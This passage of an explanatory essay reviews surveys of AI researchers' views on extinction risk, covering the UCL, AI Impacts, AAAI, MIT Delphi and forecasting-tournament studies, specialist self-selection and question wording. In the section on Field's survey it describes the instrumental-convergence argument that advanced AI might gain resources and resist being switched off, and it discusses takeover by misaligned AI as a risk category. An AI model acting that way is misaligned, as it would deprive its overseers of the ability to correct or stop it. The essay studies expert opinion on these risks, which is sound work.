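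People who hold this view often describe AI as a "normal technology", a phrase from a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have enormous effects. But they see AI as a tool that people can control and whose dangers come mostly from how people use it, not as a future superintelligence with its own aims. The best evidence that researchers see AI this way comes from University College London (UCL).

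### An open question

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that drew on a much wider pool of researchers than the AI Impacts survey. The team collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in the AI, machine learning, computer vision and language sections of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. These papers had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed a random sample of 99,516.

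The sampling frame includes people who have never published at a leading conference, scientists in other fields who use AI tools, and social scientists who study AI. This makes the survey a better guide to the views of everyone who does research involving AI, but a worse one to the views of the people who know most about the largest models. Three quarters of respondents said their job mostly involves AI.

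The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and offered no payment. Only 7.6% of the people invited started it. The team analysed 4,260 completed responses, about three quarters of them from people in universities or research organizations. UK Research and Innovation, a public funder, supported the project, according to the first report on the results, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

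The most relevant question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", was open-ended, and 3,718 people answered it.

The team first tried to sort the answers by topic with software, which didn't work well, so they did it by hand. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drafted 65 topic codes. After discussing and refining these with the rest of the team, they coded all the answers and ended up with 51 codes. Each answer could receive up to three. An answer saying that AI would destroy jobs and enrich a few billionaires, for instance, could count under both jobs and inequality. The published shares add up to about 137%, so the average answer received about 1.4 codes.

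This kind of sorting depends on judgment, as Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, says in the article for Responsible AI UK. She adds that people who knew the debates about AI could spot distinctions that software would miss. The paper gives no figure for how often a second coder would have made the same choices, so small differences between categories don't mean much.

### What researchers wrote

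The most common worry, at 10.6%, was malicious use, meaning deliberate harm by criminals or other members of the public. Misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%) followed. Existential risk, which the team described as the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, ranked sixteenth. About 126 respondents (3.4%) raised it, fewer than the 5.1% who complained about hype.

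Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. One respondent dismissed rogue superintelligence and worried instead about what armed forces and profit-hungry companies would do with much stupider systems. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as normal technology and worry mainly about how people deploy it.

UCL's open-ended question has an advantage over the ones that AI Impacts asked. A researcher who has never thought about extinction will still give a number when asked for one, and the number may mean very little. UCL's respondents had to bring up the subject themselves. Most wrote about something else, though they had presumably heard the warnings, since two widely publicized open letters on AI safety had appeared the year before.

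Consistent with this, 87% of the survey's respondents thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey. Tech Brew breaks the researchers' figure down into 54% who saw more benefits than risks and 33% who saw about as much of each. Another 9% saw more risks. The results can also be read less optimistically, since 42% of researchers thought the risks were at least as big as the benefits.

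Researchers and the public largely agreed about harms. Both groups picked disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime from a list of possible negative effects. Their choices might have differed more if researchers privately expected a disaster that ordinary people hadn't heard about, although a ready-made list limits what people can reveal.

### Researchers who think AGI is inevitable

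An obvious reply is that researchers would worry more about extinction if they expected AI to become powerful enough to cause it. UCL asked whether AGI is inevitable. 51% agreed, 24% disagreed, and 25% did neither. Of the people who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. (These figures probably refer to existential risk alone, since the two codes together could cover as much as 7.4% of all answers.)

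The difference is large in relative terms, and it supports the idea that people who take AGI seriously also take its dangers more seriously. But about 95% of the people who thought AGI was inevitable still named a worry other than extinction. This is probably the survey's most useful result for the normal technology view, because it suggests that expecting AGI is not enough to make extinction a researcher's main worry. People who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely than other respondents to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and much less likely to worry about hype (2%, against 10% of those who didn't think it was inevitable).

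On the other hand, 51% of the researchers surveyed think AGI is bound to arrive, which seems inconsistent with seeing AI as a normal technology. A machine that matches people at most intellectual tasks would not be much like electricity. But the team deliberately left AGI undefined and didn't ask when it would come, so some respondents may have been thinking of a very good assistant in ten years, and others of a thinking machine in three hundred. This makes it hard to say how many of the 51% reject the normal technology view.

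### How much the 3% leaves out

The 3.4% figure, usually rounded to 3%, is the share of researchers who wrote about existential risk when they had to name one thing, not the share who are worried about it. UCL's results for other harms show how much the two can differ. When respondents could tick as many harms as they liked, 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, and 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent, according to Tech Brew. When they had to name one thing, only 8.8% wrote about misinformation and 4.0% about privacy.

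The 3.4% figure is not enough to work out what share of researchers consider extinction a serious danger. That share could be many times higher, as it was for misinformation, or only a little higher if people either care intensely about existential risk or ignore it.

The coding also makes existential risk look rarer than it might otherwise. Four other codes cover closely related fears:

| Code | Share of answers | What it covered |
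|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | The development of superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

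The main AI Impacts question covered permanent loss of control to machines as well as extinction. In the UCL survey, a fear of losing control might have been classed under "alignment and control" or "disempowerment", and so not counted towards the 3%.

The five codes in the table cover between 4.0% and 12% of answers. Their shares add up to 12%, but one answer can have several codes, and the total would be only 4.0% if every answer under the other four codes was also about alignment and control. The true figure is probably nearer 12%. The four codes about how people use AI add up to 26.8%, and nearly 25% of answers had at least one of them, so even closely related codes didn't overlap much. If the five codes in the table overlapped to about the same degree, they would cover roughly 11% of answers.

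Not all of that 11% should count as fear of catastrophe, though. The team's example for alignment and control is about relying on AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it serves our interests, which could happen in a hospital or a bank. The example for advanced AI only calls AGI "the most interesting one", and may not express a worry. "Loss of meaning" could refer to people who miss their old jobs.

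Other categories in the table may also include catastrophic fears. A researcher who feared that someone would use AI to create a plague would presumably be counted under malicious use. Karanam notes that few of the people who wrote about misuse said what kind they meant, so we can't tell how many were thinking of something like a plague and how many were thinking of students cheating on essays.

How the team grouped the answers therefore strongly affects the headline result. Existential risk comes sixteenth among the 51 narrow codes, but if the five related codes were combined, fears about advanced AI could be slightly more common than malicious use, the largest single code. Combining only these codes would be unfair, however, and if the codes about how people use AI were also combined, that worry would still be more than twice as common as fears about advanced AI.

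Karanam accepts that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about control or alignment. The share was also about the same in universities and industry, which Karanam takes as a sign that the language of existential risk has spread from a Silicon Valley niche into the mainstream. The paper is less cautious and calls the result a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

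Even on the most generous count, almost nine in ten of the researchers who answered gave a main worry with no obvious connection to AI escaping human control. This strongly suggests that most of them don't put existential risk first, but it is only weak evidence that they think the risk is small, since people often worry most about harms that are already happening.

AI Impacts also ran its survey in 2024 and has now released the results. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The two teams' respondents probably overlapped, since many conference authors also post their papers on arXiv, but someone who read only the headlines would think the teams had surveyed different professions. The UCL team criticizes AI Impacts for asking researchers to make forecasts, and Katja Grace has answered that criticism in the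 AI Impacts FAQ.

### Surveys that didn't ask about extinction

Other surveys can make the normal technology view look better supported than it is. They show that researchers worry about power, jobs and misinformation, and like AI more than the public does. But most of these surveys included no questions about catastrophe, so they can't show that researchers worry less about it than about other things.

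Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard reported a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2025. They grouped both the scientists and members of the US public by their views of AI's risks and benefits. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, 40.9% of scientists were "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of scientists were positive about AI, compared with 4.4% of the public.

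The researchers who saw high risks were rating quite different risks from those in the AI Impacts findings, so their answers don't clearly support those findings. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022), a dissertation that used the same survey, lists all the items. Respondents rated how likely AI was to worsen inequality, give some people too much power, threaten personal liberties, displace workers, and "change what it means to be human". The other five items were possible benefits, such as better health and a stronger economy. None of the ten items mentioned catastrophe, extinction or loss of control.

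The item about what it means to be human is the closest to an existential worry, though it could just as well refer to people falling in love with chatbots. Its average rating was the lowest of the five risks, at 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. The highest was 5.2, for giving some people too much power. Bao left the item out when sorting scientists into groups because it didn't fit neatly with either the risks or the benefits.

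The survey does support one part of the normal technology view, that researchers and the public have similar worries and differ mainly in how much good they expect from AI. In a 2020 survey of the US public, the average rating for too much power was 5.1, almost the same as the scientists' average. But the average rating for better health was 5.3 among scientists and 4.0 among the public.

The group sizes are less reliable. The dissertation classed 21% of scientists as sceptical (high risks and low benefits), while the later article classed only 9.5% that way, although both put the ambivalent share at about 41%. The survey took place in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT, and included only corresponding authors at US institutions who had published between 2010 and 2020. It is useful for showing how established American scientists saw AI's social effects at that time.

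McClain, Kennedy and colleagues compared the Pew Research Center's 2024 surveys of the US public and 1,013 AI experts, and found the experts far more optimistic. Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them, compared with 24% and 43% of the public. 73% of experts also expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public.

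These questions were about work and personal life, and others covered medicine, education, news and elections. Someone could answer them all optimistically and still fear a disaster, as many optimists in the AI Impacts survey did. The Pew results are good evidence that experts aren't gloomy about AI, but almost no evidence of what they think about the risk of extinction.

### Doubts about AGI

The 2025 report of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, written by a panel of 24 experienced researchers, included a survey of 475 people, about a fifth of them students. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the views of Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had written that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thought AGI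 might arrive as early as 2026.

If most researchers think the leading companies are on the wrong track, it makes sense that they worry more about today's AI than about a future AI takeover. But a researcher can doubt that scaling will be enough and still expect AGI from some new method. This may be why 76% of respondents to this survey doubted scaling, while 51% of respondents to UCL's thought AGI was inevitable.

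Doubts about scaling don't imply a lack of concern about extinction, either. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who served on the panel, told Live Science (*Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*) that gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". Russell also co-chaired the ethics and safety chapter of AAAI (2025), which sets out the argument that, because objectives are hard to specify correctly, advanced AI would very likely pursue goals that conflict with ours, and that we would be unable to stop it.

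The 76% figure is also dated. Live Science wrote in 2025 that new models seemed to be stagnating, but that impression has not held up. Tech Brew notes that the UCL survey came before the first reasoning models. AI is now much more capable, so neither that survey nor the AAAI one can show what researchers currently think.

When asked about priorities, 77% of respondents to the AAAI survey preferred to design AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly. However, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms exist, The Decoder reports. Someone who thinks AI is risky but manageable could hold both majority views, but so could someone who fears a catastrophe and doesn't think a pause would help. The answers are therefore weak evidence of how many respondents fear a catastrophe.

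Asked about the most pressing ethical challenges, 75% of respondents chose misinformation, 59% privacy and 49% responsibility. This closely resembles the UCL results, but the exact percentages in the chapter (such as 58.75% and 49.38%) suggest that only about 160 of the 475 respondents answered this part of the survey. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, so those who answered this part were presumably more interested in ethics and safety than the rest.

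The same chapter offers another explanation for why researchers rarely bring up extinction. AI has gone through several "winters", when funding and enthusiasm collapsed after the field promised too much. AAAI says that researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future and left it to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. If so, some of UCL's respondents may have written about misinformation partly because it seemed a respectable worry for a scientist. This is plausible but hard to test, and answering a survey is much less professionally risky than publishing a speculative paper.

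### Choosing three worries from a list

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) addresses some of these problems, because it let people name more than one worry and included the larger dangers among the options. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts usually answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's views in between. The 272 experts chose the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030.

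Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). "Loss of consensus reality", roughly the worry that people will no longer agree on basic facts, and dangerous capabilities in AI systems tied at 21.6%. The leading concerns were picked only about twice as often as the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked at random.

This partly supports the sceptics. No single fear dominates, and disinformation and concentrated power rank near the top, as they would if AI were a normal technology. But weapons and dangerous AI capabilities also rank near the top, and both could lead to far larger disasters than most of UCL's respondents described. The experts may have differed from the authors UCL surveyed, and choosing from a list is easier than thinking of a worry unprompted. The question also covered only the years to 2030, which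 gave people who expect the worst dangers later little opportunity to say so.

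## The view that concern rises with knowledge of the safety arguments

Many safety specialists accept that extinction isn't most AI researchers' top concern, but think this is because most of them have never studied the case for worrying about it. Someone who has spent ten years making image classifiers more accurate knows a great deal about AI, but may have seen the arguments about losing control of it only in headlines. If this explanation is right, averaging all researchers' answers mixes informed opinions with first impressions, and we would expect researchers to become more worried as they learn more about the arguments.

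Sceptics hold the opposite theory, that the worried people are the ones who misunderstand. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 conference authors to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

### What researchers know about safety research

Severin Field tested the specialists' theory with the survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 took part. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field was doing the project.

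Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that many of the same means would help AI systems achieve very different goals. An AI built to discover medicines and one built to win at chess could both do better with more computing power, and neither could succeed if someone switched it off. Both might therefore try to gain resources and keep themselves running, even though nobody gave them those aims. Much of the case for expecting advanced AI to resist human control depends on this idea.

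In the paper's detailed results, 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the rest fell in between. The abstract overstates their unfamiliarity by saying that only 21% had heard of it. The alignment problem was better known, but a third of respondents had at most heard of it. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI more capable than they are.

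These gaps look less striking next to the answers about machine learning. Among respondents, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization and 41% of Markov random fields, though Field took both terms from Stanford machine learning courses. Researchers specialize, and many don't know the terms used in neighboring subfields.

People can also know an argument without knowing its name. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts. Only 37% knew that term even a little, so at least about 14% accepted the conclusion without knowing the term.

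### Does familiarity go with concern?

Field also asked respondents whether they agreed with nine statements about AI risk, and found two outlooks in the answers. In the first, AI is a controllable tool. People who expected future AI to have no goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent. People who expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

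The evidence for these two outlooks is a set of correlations between answers, and many respondents don't fit neatly into either. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

Respondents who knew AI safety terms were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Of those who knew "instrumental convergence", 29% expected AI to remain a tool without goals, compared with 41% of those who didn't. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it.

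That may be true, but this survey is weak evidence for it. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Only about 25 people knew either term well, and a good share of them may have been safety researchers, who learn the vocabulary for their job and were far less likely than anyone else to call the risks overstated. The average scores published for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Even a group that small could produce much of the correlation, and Field does not report it with safety researchers excluded.

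In the AI Impacts survey, which had a much larger sample, Grace and colleagues instead asked conference authors how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median probability of extinction of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought "little" or "very little".

A table in the paper's preprint almost certainly contains a mistake that makes the gap look far bigger on the broader question of how advanced AI will turn out. It lists 71% of those who had thought more as giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought less. The 71% conflicts with another table, which gives the first group a median of 5% for the same outcome. The median could not be 5% if 71% of the group answered above 10%. The most likely explanation is that someone swapped two entries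 and the 71% belongs to extremely *good* outcomes. The comparison would then be 41% against 34%, which fits both the medians and the 38% that Grace and colleagues report for the whole sample.

Conference authors who have thought more about the subject are only somewhat more worried. Those who had hardly thought about it still gave extinction a median probability of 5%, so they do not seem confident that it won't happen.

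Grace and colleagues also gave some respondents a summary of one of the central safety arguments, Stuart Russell's case that advanced AI will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and asked whether it describes an important problem. 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Many apparently understood and accepted the argument and still had other priorities.

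### What the specialists think

People who study these risks for a living are the most worried, as we would expect if knowledge raises concern. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of people who work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among conference authors.

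The question did not mention AI, so the 25% covers extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10% and added that permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad.

Of the attendees, 73% wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. But the attendees as a group leaned very slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected AGI later.

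Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group known for its pessimism about AI, ran an earlier survey of specialists in May 2021. He wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and 44 replied. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted. This outcome is broader than extinction, since humanity could survive and still miss most of what it might have achieved.

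The differences within this group are more informative than its median. Respondents from MIRI gave a median of 70%, while those from OpenAI gave 26%, and one respondent gave 2%. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would put the risk from unsolved technical safety problems above 10%, but only 11 of the 19 respondents who said they worked at those organizations did. Another survey of specialists at about the same time, which included almost nobody from MIRI, found a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. All these people knew the arguments about as well as anyone did in 2021, so differences in knowledge can't explain the gap between 2% and 70%.

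### The MIT study

The largest recent survey of specialists is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. Its participants came from 37 countries and were experts on AI's harms rather than on AI in general. They included policy advisers and risk managers as well as technical researchers. Each needed two years of relevant work or three substantial publications to qualify. Some were invited directly or nominated by a colleague, and others volunteered through a public form.

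The study ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, participants spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they expected over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and then assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions. Participants could revise their ratings between rounds, as is usual in a Delphi study. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

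| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if no new precautions are taken. Even with precautions, they gave every risk at least a 5% chance.

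The bar for a catastrophe in these numbers was far lower than extinction. More than a million deaths counted as a catastrophe, but so did more than $100 billion in financial losses, about what the worst hurricanes cost. Someone could give misalignment a 17% chance of causing that much damage and still consider extinction almost impossible. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out that the categories overlap, so the figures should not be added together.

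Participants rated only the risks they had expertise in, so those who rated misalignment had chosen to learn about it. The study's leaders acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about their own areas, and that experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than those who don't.

### Worried people choose safety work

All of these results could also arise because researchers who are already worried are more likely to move into safety work. Suppose that 1,000 researchers read the best arguments for AI risk. Both before and after reading them, 100 put the chance of extinction at 30% and the other 900 put it at 3%. If 20 of the worried researchers and five of the others then move into safety work, the median estimate among the new specialists will be 30%. As a group, they will know far more about the arguments than their old colleagues and be far more worried,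 but their estimates will be the same as before they read the arguments.

The same process could explain the AI Impacts result. Grace and colleagues say themselves that people who think a lot about AI's effects may do so because they are already concerned.

Invitations can add to the effect. After the organizers of the 2026 summit published their results, a critic in the field complained that they had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas and had given them essays promoting some of those ideas. The organizers thought the first point was fair for an event about existential risk, but doubted that the essays had much influence.

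Self-selection also affects the sample of conference authors. People who think AI might kill everyone have a reason not to spend their careers making it more powerful, so some of them may never become conference authors, or may stop publishing. The 5% median could therefore underestimate how concerned informed people would be, just as the summit's 25% could overestimate it.

### Do the arguments change minds?

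Following the same people before and after they hear the safety arguments is a better way to find out whether learning the arguments raises concern than comparing specialists with other researchers. Those two groups already differed before the specialists learned the arguments, so comparing them can't settle the question.

For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised objections and took questions. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, the average estimate of the risk rose by 12 percentage points, and nobody's estimate fell. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

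This is decent evidence that an hour of argument can raise newcomers' concern, at least briefly. But the audience had chosen to hear the co-author of a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its median estimate was already around 50% before the talk. There was no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more worry afterwards. The answers from before the talk also fit poorly with the view that concern rises with knowledge, because people's estimates did not differ significantly by how much they had already heard.

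Field tried something similar with AI experts, but included a comparison group. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. With 87 people spread over four texts, and less than five minutes of reading, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

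Longer conversations seem to have more effect. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers and presented the main arguments for AI risk to them. Nearly all had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Of the 97, 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. They were split on whether the arguments were sound. Some sceptics thought that developers would solve the problems in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch dangerous behaviour before release.

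Five to six months later, 51% told Gates that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Almost everyone contacted for the follow-up replied, which is rare in this field. The invitation to the interviews had not mentioned AI safety, so it probably did not attract people who specifically wanted to discuss catastrophic risk. But few people accepted it, and Gates thinks this biased the sample towards friendly people, who may also be more inclined to tell an interviewer that the conversation mattered. A "lasting effect" could mean that someone now expects a catastrophe, or only that they take the subject more seriously than before.

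### Months of debate

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more demanding test later in 2022, a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI and other dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the near future. From June to October they exchanged written arguments, and they could earn money by persuading each other.

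Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Some participants later blamed the format, saying that replies took too long and that comment threads were a poor way to explore a deep disagreement. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The specialists were also not a neutral group, since 42% of them had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

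In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who this time also talked by video. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and by the end each side could summarize the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not credit the debate for their changes. Three of the six worried people who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk.

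This is the best evidence against the idea that sceptics are unconcerned only because they haven't met the arguments, since these sceptics studied them for the equivalent of two working weeks and barely changed their views. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary AI researchers, because the institute had picked people who already disagreed strongly, and most of the sceptics were professional-standard forecasters rather than machine learning researchers. A researcher who publishes at conferences but has never thought about extinction may be much easier to persuade, as the newcomers at Harvard were.

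It is also unclear which side judges better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that accuracy on such questions did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk.

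Informed people disagree mostly about the future. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, but seldom about current facts. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, expects countermeasures to keep pace with new dangers, as they have with earlier technologies, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final. Podcast guests are not typical researchers, but reading more about AI safety is unlikely to settle a disagreement of this kind.

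### How to tell learning from self-selection

The cleanest way to test whether learning the safety arguments raises concern would be an experiment on ordinary conference authors. Researchers would draw names at random from a conference's author list and pay people enough that most take part. They would ask each participant for a probability of extinction, then randomly assign each one to spend several hours on the best arguments for AI risk, the best arguments against it, or an unrelated topic. Participants would answer the same question again immediately afterwards and a year later. A short test would measure what they had learned, which is more reliable than asking whether they recognize a term.

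The group that studied the case against AI risk matters as much as the group that studied the case for it. If studying the case against lowered people's estimates of the risk as much as studying the case for raised them, people would just be moving towards whatever they had read last, and the specialists' high estimates might reflect one-sided reading.

The experiment would need many more people than Field had, which was about 22 per text. Answers to the main AI Impacts question had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 23 percentage points. With that much variation, each group would need about 520 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference between the group averages, though using each person's first answer as a baseline would reduce that number.

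An experiment would show whether arguments can raise concern, but not whether they are why today's specialists are worried. Finding that out would require surveying doctoral students in their first year, before most have settled on a subject, and following them for a decade. If those who went into safety research were already far more worried than their classmates at the start, self-selection would explain most of the gap. If they started with similar views and grew more worried later, the likely cause would be learning or the influence of worried colleagues.

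## How the wording of a question changes the answer

The three most quoted figures on what AI researchers think about catastrophe are the conference authors' median estimate of 5%, the 36% of language researchers who called a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible, and the 3% of UCL's respondents who named existential risk as their main worry. A single group of researchers could produce all three figures because the questions differ, yet people often quote one to rebut another.

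### Ten researchers, three results

Suppose ten researchers put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

Suppose three teams survey the same ten AI researchers, whose views don't change between surveys. The first team asks for the probability of extinction from AI and reports a median of 5% or a mean of 10.3%. The second asks whether extinction is plausible. If all ten researchers call anything with at least a 10% chance plausible, four say yes, and the team reports 40%. The third asks what worries each researcher most. If only the researcher who put the probability at 50% names extinction, the team reports 10%, and a journalist could write that nine in ten AI researchers worry more about something else.

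The agreement figure depends heavily on what people mean by "plausible":

| Lowest chance that counts as "plausible" | Share who agree |
|---|---|
| 1% | 80% |
| 2% | 70% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% |

Lowering the threshold from 10% to 5% changes the result from a minority to a majority, and either threshold is a reasonable use of the word. The median and the share who name this risk as their top worry stay the same.

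The real answers also depend on where respondents draw the line. On AI Impacts' broader question about how advanced AI will turn out, 58% of conference authors gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but only 38% gave it at least 10%. If they had instead been asked whether they agreed that such an outcome was plausible, and had counted only chances of at least 10% as plausible, about 38% would have agreed. That is almost the same as the 36% among language researchers, who look less worried than conference authors only if a 5% chance counts as plausible. The figures alone don't show that the two groups disagree, though they don't prove that they think alike either, since the questions described different outcomes and nobody knows where respondents drew the line.

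The 3% is harder to reconcile with the other two. At least 5% of conference authors put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 70% or more, and it would be odd for someone who believed that to worry more about fake news. Counting UCL's closely related categories, such as alignment and control, raises the 3% to about 11%, which resolves the discrepancy. If those categories are left out, either UCL's respondents were less worried than the conference authors, or some of the people who answered 70% or more didn't really believe their answer.

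### The case against asking for probabilities

Some critics think the AI Impacts questions produce alarming answers by design. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take the survey, objected in particular to being told to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He told Scientific American that almost any answer to such questions could support alarming conclusions.

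The broader question does assume that such machines will arrive. The three direct questions about extinction don't, so respondents could allow for the chance that they never will. If the assumption had inflated the answers, the direct questions should have produced lower ones, but their means were higher (14.4% to 19.4%, against 9%). However, respondents reached the direct questions at the end of the survey, after they had spent time imagining such machines, so the assumption may have influenced those answers too.

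Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, or what the AI could do and when. But the one question that named a cause, human inability to control advanced AI, received the highest estimates. A more detailed scenario might therefore have raised the estimates, perhaps because a specific story makes a disaster easier to imagine.

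O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL make the more basic objection that AI Impacts treated researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge, and that doing so hides the diversity and uncertainty normal in science.

The complaint about diversity applies more to the headlines than to the survey. Grace and colleagues published the wide spread of answers as well as the averages. Asking for a number also reveals more disagreement than sorting people into two groups.

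The complaint about uncertainty is stronger. One researcher may answer 5% after years of thought, and another because 5 sounds suitably small, and the results don't distinguish between them. Asking people how far their estimate could reasonably move in either direction would help.

The way a survey asks for a probability can also change the answer greatly. Karger and colleagues, who reported on the 2022 forecasting tournament, asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. One group answered in the usual way. The other saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered as "1 in X". The second group's estimates were almost a million times lower.

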